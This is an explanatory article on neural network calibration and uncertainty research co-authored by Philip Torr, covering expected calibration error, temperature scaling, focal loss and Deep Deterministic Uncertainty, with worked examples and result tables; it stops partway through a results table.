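# Philip Torr's research on neural network calibration and uncertainty estimation

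## What it means for a network's confidence to be reliable

A neural network that classifies images outputs a probability along with each answer. Engineers would like to act on that probability, for example by sending a doubtful medical scan to a doctor, but they can do so only if it matches how often the network is right. Philip Torr, a professor at the University of Oxford, has co-authored a series of papers on how to measure that match and how to improve it. The main ones, in order of date, are:

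- Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, asked whether a different training loss can keep a classifier from becoming overconfident.
- Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether a single network can tell an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one. The conference version followed in 2023.
- Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared 80 language models to find out which ways of extracting their uncertainty work best.
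- Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked whether hedging words such as "probably" can carry a language model's confidence.
- Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, asked whether one fitted number can correct a language model's confidence in the meaning of an answer, as opposed to its exact wording.

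Torr leads the Torr Vision Group, which began in computer vision and now works on AI safety and AI for science. His 1995 doctoral thesis was about outlier detection. In a conference paper with the same title, *Outlier detection and motion segmentation* (1993), this meant finding image points whose motion does not fit the rest of the scene. In 2020 he listed the self-driving company FiveAI as a second affiliation. All five papers above are joint work, mostly with students or other colleagues as first authors, so their claims are not Torr's alone.

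### Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

A classifier assigns a probability to every class it knows, and its answer is the class with the highest one. That highest probability is the network's *confidence*: the probability it gives to its own answer being right. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated network gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the perfect case as

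P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

This is a condition on many predictions taken together. A single answer at 0.8 turns out right or wrong, and neither outcome shows whether 0.8 was the correct number to attach to it. Nor can anyone check the condition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a finite test set may hold only one answer at, say, 0.8137. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into M bins of similar confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and compare averages within each bin. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over these bins, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

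ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the total number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the fraction of those that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them at confidence 0.95, and 51 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.85. It gives the other 40 at confidence 0.65, and 26 of those are right, which is an accuracy of exactly 0.65. The gap is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second, so

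ECE = (60/100) × 0.10 + (40/100) × 0 = 0.06.

Papers often write this as 6%. The figure is an average, so not every confidence is off by six points. In this example, all of the error comes from the high-confidence answers, which a user would be most inclined to accept without checking. For cases where the worst error matters more than the average, Guo and colleagues suggested the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.10 here.

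A *reliability plot* shows the same information bin by bin. The horizontal axis is confidence, and the height of each bar is the accuracy of the predictions in that bin. If a network is perfectly calibrated, every bar ends on the diagonal. A bar that ends below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, and one that ends above it indicates underconfidence. In the example, the bar at 0.95 ends at 0.85, and the bar at 0.65 ends on the diagonal. The plot does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few inputs.

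ECE has known weaknesses. Overconfident answers can cancel out underconfident ones in the same bin. A trained network also tends to put most of its answers in the top bins, which then dominate the total. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore also reported *adaptive ECE* in the focal loss paper, which moves the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Another weakness is that ECE measures only confidence in the predicted class. A network can have the right confidence in its first choices and still divide the remaining probability badly among the other classes. Dokania, one of Torr's regular co-authors, stressed this difference in the tutorial *Calibration of Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2023). Even so, ECE remains the most common calibration measure in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

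### Softmax and temperature

The probabilities come from a simple formula applied at the very end of the network. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a *logit*, which can be any number. The *softmax* function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so that they become positive numbers adding up to one. With a *temperature* T included, the probability of class i is

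pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. Ordinary softmax has T = 1.

If a network gives three classes the logits (4, 1, 0), their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At T = 2 the logits shrink to (2, 0.5, 0) and the probabilities become about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The first class is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin. *Entropy*, the sum of −p × log p over the classes, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Here it rises from about 0.27 to 0.75 (with natural logarithms). The maximum for three classes is about 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

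*Temperature scaling* uses this effect to correct a network's confidence after training. An engineer tries different values of T on labelled data that the network has not trained on, and keeps the one that gives the lowest *cross-entropy*. Cross-entropy, which is also the standard loss for training classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the examples. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so temperature scaling changes the network's confidence but not its answers or accuracy. Because classifiers are usually overconfident, the fitted temperature is typically above 1, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes.

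### The 2017 finding that modern networks were overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that this no longer held, and their paper started the research on calibrating modern networks. They compared LeNet, an older five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet. ECE was between 4 and 10% on most of the image and text datasets they tried. The two clear exceptions were a set of house-number photographs and a set of news articles, on which the networks made so few errors that there was little room for a gap between confidence and accuracy.

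To look for causes, they changed one feature of a network at a time. ECE grew as they added layers or made them wider. It was also higher with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, even though batch normalisation slightly improved accuracy. They did not claim causation, but they proposed a mechanism involving cross-entropy. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, the loss is still above zero, and training can reduce it further by raising confidence. Moving the correct class from 0.94 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that example from about 0.06 to 0.01 without changing the answer. On new images, where some answers are wrong, the extra confidence does harm. In one training run, cross-entropy on the test images got worse while test error fell from 29%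 to 27%, so the network's probabilities were getting worse even as its classifications improved.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. More flexible corrections did no better. Matrix scaling, which passes the logits through a full linear transformation, has about ten thousand adjustable numbers when there are 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 images available for the adjustment and left the ECE at 25.49%, worse than with no correction. Adjusting a single number removed most of the error, which suggests that the network's logits were mostly too large by a common factor.

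Temperature scaling has limits that motivated much of the later work. Guo and colleagues assumed that the data used to fit T came from the same source as the data the network would later be used on. Mukhoti and colleagues pointed out in the focal loss paper that a temperature fitted beforehand no longer calibrates the network when the data shifts, and that a temperature above 1 lowers confidence in correct answers as well as incorrect ones. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022), which Torr also co-authored, Joy, Pinto and colleagues responded by predicting a separate temperature for each input, since some inputs need more confidence and others less.

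Tao and colleagues compared 80 language models and found that larger ones tended to be better calibrated, so the link between size and overconfidence has not held there either.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A network can have good reason to be uncertain in two different situations. The first is when the data are ambiguous or noisy, which produces *aleatoric* uncertainty. Suppose a classifier trained only on handwritten digits is shown a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. People would disagree about it, and a thousand more examples like it would come with a mixture of both labels, so more data would not remove the uncertainty. The correct output is a probability of 0.5 for each digit, and further training should not push either one higher.

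Suppose the same classifier is given a photograph of a shirt. The picture is unambiguous, but it is *out-of-distribution* (OoD), meaning it is unlike the data the model was trained on. The resulting uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from a lack of relevant training data and shrinks when such data is added. In this case, engineers could resolve the difficulty by adding clothing to the training set as its own class.

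A digit classifier's softmax probabilities handle a picture of a shirt badly, because the ten probabilities must add up to one and none of them stands for "not a digit". One network might give the shirt a 0.9 chance of being an 8, while another, trained on the same digits, spreads its probability over all ten. If the probabilities are even, they look like the output for a digit too smudged to read. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, by Mukhoti and colleagues, addresses this confusion, using ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing as its test case.

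Good calibration doesn't help here, because an ECE measured on digits doesn't show how reliable the network's confidence is on shirts. Dokania made the same point in his tutorial and added a second requirement, that a network's uncertainty should rise as inputs move away from the training data. In *RegMixup* (2022), Pinto, Yang and colleagues, including Torr, tried to train networks to do this. They started from Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, and found that using it alone often made OoD detection much worse, apparently because entropy was high on familiar images too. Keeping the ordinary loss and adding the Mixup loss as a second term improved both accuracy and OoD detection.

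The standard tool for measuring epistemic uncertainty is the *deep ensemble*, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the measure. On the scrawled digit, all the members should give 4 and 9 roughly equal probability, so each is uncertain but they agree with one another. The training data did not determine the output for the shirt, so one member may predict 8 and another 3. Ensembles have generally given the best uncertainty estimates among the established methods, but an ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

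### Discrimination

*Discrimination* is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, or familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Deciding which answers to check or which inputs to reject requires a score that does this well. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For answers, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For OoD detection, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted the same way.

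The 100 predictions from the worked example, 77 right and 23 wrong, have an AUROC of about 64%. Most pairs of one right and one wrong answer are either tied or in the correct order. If the confidence of the first group is lowered from 0.95 to 0.85, ECE drops to zero, but AUROC stays at 64% because the order of the answers is the same. A network that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.77 would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 50% and its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to check. Conversely, if every right answer had confidence 0.75 and every wrong one 0.55, AUROC would be 100% and ECE would be 0.32. A cut-off at 0.65 would then catch every error, even though neither confidence value was accurate as a probability.

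Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence in this example, but with three or more classes it can lower one input's confidence more than another's. The order of inputs may then change even though no answer does. Lamb and colleagues criticised earlier work on language models for reporting discrimination but not calibration.

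## Training a classifier to be less overconfident: focal loss

Focal loss changes how a network is trained, whereas temperature scaling corrects the network's confidence after training has distorted it. Mukhoti and colleagues first tracked one network through training to find out when it became overconfident.

### How overconfidence develops during training

They trained a 50-layer ResNet for 350 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After epoch 150, when they cut the size of the weight updates by a factor of ten, the average cross-entropy on the test images began to rise, and ECE rose with it. The increase in cross-entropy came entirely from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The entropy of the softmax output fell on both groups, so the network was becoming more confident even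 when it was wrong.

Guo and colleagues had already proposed that a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident, even after it classifies its training images correctly. Mukhoti and colleagues traced that confidence to growth in the network's weights, which enlarges the logits. A probability of exactly 1 would require infinitely large logits, so further growth can always lower the loss. The ResNet had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300, but over the next 50 epochs it moved more training images into the highest confidence bin.

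The effect is clearest in a two-weight logistic regression that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on synthetic data with 10% of the labels flipped. Cross-entropy and focal loss produced the same decision boundary, but the weights grew much larger under cross-entropy, and almost all of that model's mistakes had confidence above 90%. The evidence from the ResNet is less direct. A conference reviewer pointed out that its last-layer weights shrank from about epoch 5 onwards, whichever loss they used. However, the plots show that the cross-entropy network began with smaller last-layer weights than the focal loss networks and had larger ones by epoch 250.

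Stopping training early is not a good solution because it makes the network less accurate. Keeping the cross-entropy network from epoch 151, which had the lowest ECE on validation data, reduced test ECE from 4.35% to 1.69% but raised the error rate from 4.95% to 7.34%.

### How focal loss limits confidence

Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection, where easy examples can swamp the hard ones. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss on one example is

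focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

where γ is a number that the engineer chooses. With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger γ shrinks the loss on examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. With γ = 3, an example at p = 0.9 has its loss cut a thousandfold, from 0.105 to 0.0001, while one at p = 0.1 keeps almost three quarters of its loss.

Mukhoti and colleagues gave two reasons why this should improve calibration. One is an inequality, which holds for γ of at least 1:

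focal loss ≥ KL(q ‖ p̂) − γ H(p̂)

Here q is the label distribution, p̂ is the network's predicted distribution, H is entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p̂ is from q. Cross-entropy training minimises the KL term alone. The added entropy term favours more spread-out predictions. With a *one-hot* label, which puts all the probability on one class, focal loss raises only the correct class's part of the entropy, −p log p, where p is the predicted probability of that class. That part is zero at p = 1 and largest near p = 0.37, so it favours predictions that are less than certain.

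The inequality suggests that focal loss produces this behaviour but doesn't prove it, because the two sides can reach their minima at different values of p. For γ = 3 and a one-hot label, the right-hand side is lowest at a p of about 0.63, whereas the focal loss keeps falling until p = 1.

Their other reason concerns the speed of training, and it explains more. The gradient of the focal loss, which determines each weight update, equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

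g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

For an example at p = 0.1 with γ = 5, the gradient is about a third larger than under cross-entropy (g ≈ 1.35). At p = 0.9 with γ = 3, it is about 250 times smaller (g ≈ 0.004). The loss is still lowest at p = 1, but training slows almost to a halt long before p reaches that value. If γ is too large, training stops too early. At γ = 7, g is already close to zero when p is 0.5 and the network is still uncertain.

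They proposed a schedule called FLSD-53 (sample-dependent focal loss with values 5 and 3) to avoid choosing one γ for all examples. It sets γ to 5 when the current p is below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise. They chose these values so that g crosses 1 when p is roughly 0.2 to 0.25. Examples that the network gets badly wrong then receive larger updates than under cross-entropy, and the rest receive smaller ones. A reviewer asked why the cut-off should be 0.25 and not 0.3 or 0.5, and objected that the schedule replaces one adjustable number with several.

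### Results on images and text

The experiments covered 11 combinations of dataset and network. Besides cross-entropy, the comparison included three other training methods:

- Brier loss, the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the label;
- label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes;
- MMCE, a penalty that approximates the calibration error.

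The table gives the ECE in percent for seven of the combinations, before and after temperature scaling. Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes, 20 Newsgroups contains news articles, and SST contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy, before | FLSD-53, before | Cross-entropy, after | FLSD-53, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 4.50 | 3.42 | 2.00 |
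| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 20.98 | 3.73 | 4.27 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 | 1.55 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.41 | 1.87 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 | 1.76 | 5.48 | 1.76 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 17.92 | 6.92 | 2.39 | 2.19 |
| SST, Tree-LSTM | 7.37 | 9.19 | 2.62 | 1.83 |

Mukhoti and colleagues found a lower ECE with FLSD-53 than with cross-entropy in 10 of the 11 combinations before temperature scaling and in all 11 after it, though some of the differences after scaling are negligible. Brier loss came closer to FLSD-53 than cross-entropy did, and their confidence intervals often overlapped. The case for the schedule itself is weak, because a fixed γ of 3 gave a lower ECE than FLSD-53 in three combinations before temperature scaling and in five after it. Accuracy changed little in most cases, but the error rate on 20 Newsgroups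 rose from 26.68% to 27.98%.

SST is the exception before temperature scaling. The best temperature for FLSD-53 on SST was 0.7, and a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so the network had been underconfident. With γ fixed at 3, ECE on SST was 16.05%. SST was the only dataset with two classes, which matters for the theory discussed below.

Focal loss also reduced a side effect of temperature scaling, which lowers confidence in correct answers as well as wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy needed a temperature of 2.8, and after scaling only 11.5% of the test images still had confidence of 0.99 or more. The network trained with focal loss needed a temperature of only 1.1, and 31.1% of the images stayed at that level, 99.7% of them classified correctly. A system that accepts only answers with confidence of at least 0.99 could therefore handle nearly three times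 as many images if its network were trained with focal loss.

Focal loss can greatly improve calibration while barely improving a network's performance on its task. In an English-to-German translation test, focal loss with γ = 1 cut ECE from 10.16% to 1.69% but raised the translation quality score (BLEU) only from 26.31 to 26.39.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

They also tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 could recognise unfamiliar images, using photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They scored each image by the entropy of the softmax output, which can be low even on an unfamiliar input. With ResNet-110, AUROC was 61.71% for cross-entropy, 90.83% for FLSD-53, 94.80% for Brier loss and 96.74% for focal loss with γ fixed at 3. With Wide-ResNet, even cross-entropy scored 96.82%, and FLSD-53 scored 98.29%, so the choice of network mattered as much as the loss. On noisy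 versions of the CIFAR-10 images, FLSD-53 scored highest with both networks, one to two points above Brier loss.

The submitted version of Mukhoti and colleagues' paper described focal loss models as "significantly more robust to out-of-distribution samples" and relied on histograms as evidence. Several reviewers asked for these AUROC figures or more cautious wording, and one wanted calibration results on corrupted images. After the reply, that reviewer noted that the new results measured how well the networks detected corrupted images, not how well calibrated they were on them, and considered the main request unfulfilled. All four reviewers supported acceptance, and the meta-review asked for clearer wording about unfamiliar inputs. The evidence therefore covers how well the networks detect two kinds of unfamiliar image, but leaves open whether their confidence remains calibrated when the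 data shift.

### The objection that focal loss is not a proper loss

A loss is *strictly proper* if its expected value is lowest only when the network reports the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is strictly proper. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020), Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero.

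Suppose the first class in a two-class problem is correct for 90% of the inputs that look a certain way, and γ = 3. If the network assigns that class a probability of 0.9, its expected focal loss is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1.68, or about 0.168. If it assigns 0.65, the expected loss is about 0.045, which is close to the minimum. Expected cross-entropy, however, is lower at 0.9 (0.325) than at 0.65 (0.493). A network that minimised the focal loss perfectly would therefore be underconfident by about 25 percentage points on these inputs.

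Charoenphakdee and colleagues also proved that the minimiser still gives the highest probability to the class with the highest true probability, so the distortion does not change the predicted class. In two-class problems the minimiser is always underconfident, except when the classes are equally likely or one is certain. With more classes it is underconfident whenever its confidence is above 0.5, but it can be overconfident at low confidence, which the entropy argument does not predict.

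The distortion has an exact inverse that uses the same function g. Dividing each reported probability by its own g, then rescaling the results to add up to one, recovers the true probabilities without any fitting. In the example, 0.65 / 0.146 is about 4.46 and 0.35 / 0.740 is about 0.47, and the first number is 90% of their total.

Mukhoti and colleagues had anticipated the objection in a footnote, which acknowledged that focal loss is not proper in general but noted that minimising it does make the prediction equal the label when labels are one-hot, as they are in most classification datasets. This is correct for a single example, but a dataset can contain inputs that have different labels even though they are identical or the network cannot tell them apart. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, gave the example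 of an input that occurs 100 times in the training data, 80 times with a positive label and 20 times with a negative one. The network must give the same prediction all 100 times, even though every label is one-hot. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability of a positive label is 0.8, while focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when it is around 0.62. The footnote applies fully only if the network can fit every label separately, and in that case the loss is lowest when the network is certain about every training example.

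### Why an improper loss can still improve calibration

Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggested that focal loss gives good results despite favouring the wrong probabilities because it makes networks less confident, which offsets the overconfidence large networks develop when they fit their training data too closely. Their experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10, the best γ was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one, and it rose to 3 when they gave the largest network only a tenth of the data. Their exact correction increased ECE on CIFAR-10 because it removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the overconfidence. Focal loss was worse calibrated than cross-entropy on most of the 30 other datasets they tested.

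Komisarenko and Kull proved that training with focal loss is equivalent to applying a fixed, confidence-raising transformation to the network's output and then training with a proper loss. The proper loss fits the transformed probabilities to the training labels, but the network is used without the transformation, so its confidence is lower than its accuracy on the training data would justify. Accuracy is also lower on new data than on the training data, so the reduced confidence can roughly match it.

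They also estimated that, for common values of γ, the transformation resembles temperature scaling with T between 0.4 and 0.5, while cross-entropy networks typically need a T of 2 to 2.5 on new data. The product of the two temperatures is about 1, which agrees with the temperatures near 1 that Mukhoti and colleagues found for focal loss on images. The calculation assumes that both losses leave the same gap between training and test data. Focal loss doesn't adjust γ to that gap, so a poorly matched γ leaves the network miscalibrated. The underconfidence on SST is consistent with a γ that is too high.

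If focal loss only built in a temperature, temperature scaling a cross-entropy network should work equally well. In Komisarenko and Kull's own tests, averaged over five training runs of ResNet-50, it worked at least as well only on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. After temperature scaling, ECE on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) was 3.01% for cross-entropy and 1.89% for FLSD-53, and on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) it was 5.57% and 2.06%. On CIFAR-10 cross-entropy did better, with 1.03% against 1.30%. Mukhoti and colleagues, using the same network and the same kind of bins, had found FLSD-53 ahead on that dataset, with 1.26% against 2.14%.

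### A separate temperature for each input

Torr's group later returned to correcting confidence after training. Joy and colleagues could not learn their input-specific temperatures from the original training data, because a trained network classifies nearly all of it correctly and would learn to be confident on every input.

Their method uses held-out data and leaves the classifier unchanged. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers, learns what the classifier's internal features typically look like for each class. For a new input, it scores how typical the features are of each class, and a small second network turns the scores into a temperature. In their preliminary plots, misclassified images tended to lie far from the centre of their class. Training the added parts took less than a minute on most datasets.

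With a Wide-ResNet trained on cross-entropy, the method gave a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling, at 0.76% against 0.93% on CIFAR-10 and 2.95% against 3.76% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 gain is no larger than the variation between training runs. For a network trained with Brier loss on CIFAR-10, both corrections made calibration worse, raising ECE from 0.92% to 1.88% with one temperature and to 1.65% with a temperature per input. In *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, Qian, Liang and Adams (2025) wrote that input-dependent temperatures had brought substantial improvements, but that more flexible methods still struggle to beat a single temperature consistently, probably because one parameter very rarely overfits.

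### Focal loss among later methods

Several successors try to correct the underconfidence. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) keeps the focal form but widens the gap between the correct class and a rival class, so that confidence can rise where the network separates the two well. AdaFocal, which *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) discusses, adjusts γ during training according to whether the network is over- or underconfident on groups of validation examples. This addresses the mismatch between a fixed γ and the dataset, but Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce AdaFocal's reported ECE, even after contacting its developers.

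Focal loss itself has become a standard baseline. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) counts it among the three most popular training-time methods, and *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) includes it among the six against which it tests a new one. Its results in recent comparisons depend on the setting:

- *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) found that focal loss or label smoothing often gave the lowest ECE for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, but that the ranking changed with the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.
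- *Socrates Loss* (2026) reports that fixed-γ focal loss generally lagged behind FLSD-53 and its own new loss, but calibrated better than FLSD-53 on a set of food photographs.
- In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025), focal loss produced worse calibration than an uncorrected network on one version of CIFAR-100.

Post-training corrections have also improved. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) introduces SMART, which further reduced ECE on networks already trained with focal loss. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it cut the ECE of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 3.65% to 0.52% without retraining. An engineer with an existing classifier and some labelled data therefore has little reason to retrain it with focal loss just to reduce ECE. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) combines the two approaches by making the post-training correction part of training,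 with either cross-entropy or a calibration-aware loss.

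## Telling unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones: Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Focal loss and temperature scaling both adjust a network's softmax output. Mukhoti and colleagues, including Torr and Yarin Gal of Oxford's computer science department, argued that this output cannot measure both ambiguity and unfamiliarity, however well calibrated it is. Its entropy is high on ambiguous inputs, as it should be, but can take almost any value on unfamiliar ones. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), keeps softmax entropy as the measure of ambiguity and adds a separate score for unfamiliarity. DDU computes both in one pass through a single network.

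### Why softmax entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs

The argument starts from deep ensembles. Averaging the members' probabilities gives a single prediction, and the entropy of that average, called *predictive entropy*, splits exactly into two parts:

H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; ω | x, D] + E[ H[Y | x, ω] ]

Here x is the input, Y is its unknown class, D is the training data and ω is the weights of one member. The last term is the average entropy of the members' own predictions, which measures aleatoric uncertainty. The middle term is the *mutual information* between the class and the weights. It is large when the members disagree, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

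An ensemble of two illustrates this split on the scrawled digit and the shirt described earlier. For the scrawl, both members assign probability 0.5 to 4 and 0.5 to 9. Predictive entropy and the members' average entropy are both 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so mutual information is zero. For the shirt, one member assigns probability 1 to 8 and the other assigns probability 1 to 3. Their average again gives two digits 0.5 each, so predictive entropy is still 0.69, but each member's entropy is zero, so mutual information is 0.69. Predictive entropy alone cannot separate the shirt from the scrawl. A single member does even worse, because its softmax entropy is zero on the shirt and 0.69 on the scrawl.

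Mukhoti and colleagues' Proposition 5.2 generalises this example. Suppose two inputs have predictive entropies within ε of each other, and the first has higher mutual information by more than δ, where δ is at least ε. The networks' average softmax entropy must then be lower on the first input by more than δ − ε, so at least some of the networks give the first, less familiar input the lower softmax entropy. If disagreement within an ensemble is a good sign that an input is unfamiliar, then some single networks trained in the same way will rank such pairs wrongly, and an engineer who trains only one network cannot know in advance whether it is one of them. The proposition does not establish how many networks fail, or by how much in practice.

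Mukhoti and colleagues illustrated the point with five small networks trained on one-dimensional data. All five had high softmax entropy where the labels were ambiguous. In a gap with no training data, entropy was high for some networks and low for others. The mutual information computed from all five was high only in that gap.

This qualifies the focal loss paper's detection results, which relied on softmax entropy. CIFAR-10 is a curated dataset with few ambiguous images, so entropy is a good measure of how unfamiliar an input is. High AUROC on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show that the same score would work on data with many ambiguous images.

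### How the method works

A network's *features* are the numbers that its last convolutional layer passes on to the final classification step. DDU checks whether the features of a new input lie in a region where training examples were common. This fails under *feature collapse*, when a network that has only learned to tell digits apart gives a shirt the same features as an 8. To prevent it, distances between features should roughly follow distances between inputs:

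K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂)

Here f(x) is the feature vector of input x, d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. This is a *bi-Lipschitz* condition. The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from changing the features a lot.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier with cross-entropy as usual, but with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input x to its output g(x), so a difference between two inputs survives unless g cancels it. *Spectral normalisation* limits how far a layer's weights can stretch a difference.
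2. Run the training set through the finished network once, and fit one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, using their mean and covariance. The density of a feature vector z is then q(z) = Σ_y q(z | y) q(y), where q(y) is the share of training examples in class y.
3. For a new input, look at the density first. If it is low, treat the input as unfamiliar and disregard the softmax probabilities.
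4. If the density is high, look at the softmax entropy. Low entropy indicates a clear input and high entropy an ambiguous one.

Step 1 encourages the bi-Lipschitz condition but does not guarantee it. If g always shrinks differences, it cannot cancel them, and the lower bound holds. In the digit experiment, however, each layer was allowed to stretch differences by a factor of up to 3, so that argument does not apply. The evidence that the features preserve distances is therefore experimental.

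The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues kept both because a single mixture of Gaussians generally will not both fit the features best and give calibrated class probabilities. Keeping them separate lets an engineer apply temperature scaling to the softmax without changing the density.

### Clear digits, ambiguous digits and clothing

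To test the separation, they built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with an equal number of artificial ones that resemble two digits at once. They made the artificial digits by blending the compressed codes of two real digits and decoding the result. For unfamiliar inputs, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

A clear 7 has high density because its features are close to those of the 7s in the training set. It also has low softmax entropy, so the system can accept the answer. A digit halfway between 4 and 9 also has high density, because the training set contained many like it. But its entropy is high, so the system can report that the image is ambiguous. A shirt has low density, so the system rejects it whatever the softmax output is.

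Softmax entropy separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 83 to 84% for all three networks they tried. Feature density reached 71.41% for LeNet and 89.01% for VGG-16, neither of which has residual connections, and 99.91% for an 18-layer ResNet with spectral normalisation. They also trained the ResNet on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. Feature density on test images rose with more training data while softmax entropy stayed about the same, which matches the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

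DDU simplifies two methods from 2020. DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification) replaces the softmax layer with distances to one central point per class. SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process) replaces it with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Both require substantial changes to training, and neither separates the two kinds of uncertainty. In DUQ, for example, a digit that could be either a 4 or a 9 is far from both central points, so it gets a high uncertainty score, just as an image of a shirt would.

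### Results on unfamiliar photographs

The table gives AUROC in percent for a Wide-ResNet, averaged over 25 training runs. The ensemble has five networks, and its uncertainty score is either predictive entropy or mutual information.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | Softmax entropy | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.44 | 94.00 | 97.86 | 97.73 | 97.18 |
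| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.39 | 91.13 | 91.34 | 92.13 | 91.33 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 88.42 | 89.97 | 91.07 | 90.06 | 90.90 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 77.42 | 85.71 | 87.53 | 79.54 | 77.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 81.53 | 78.85 | 83.13 | 82.95 | 82.82 |

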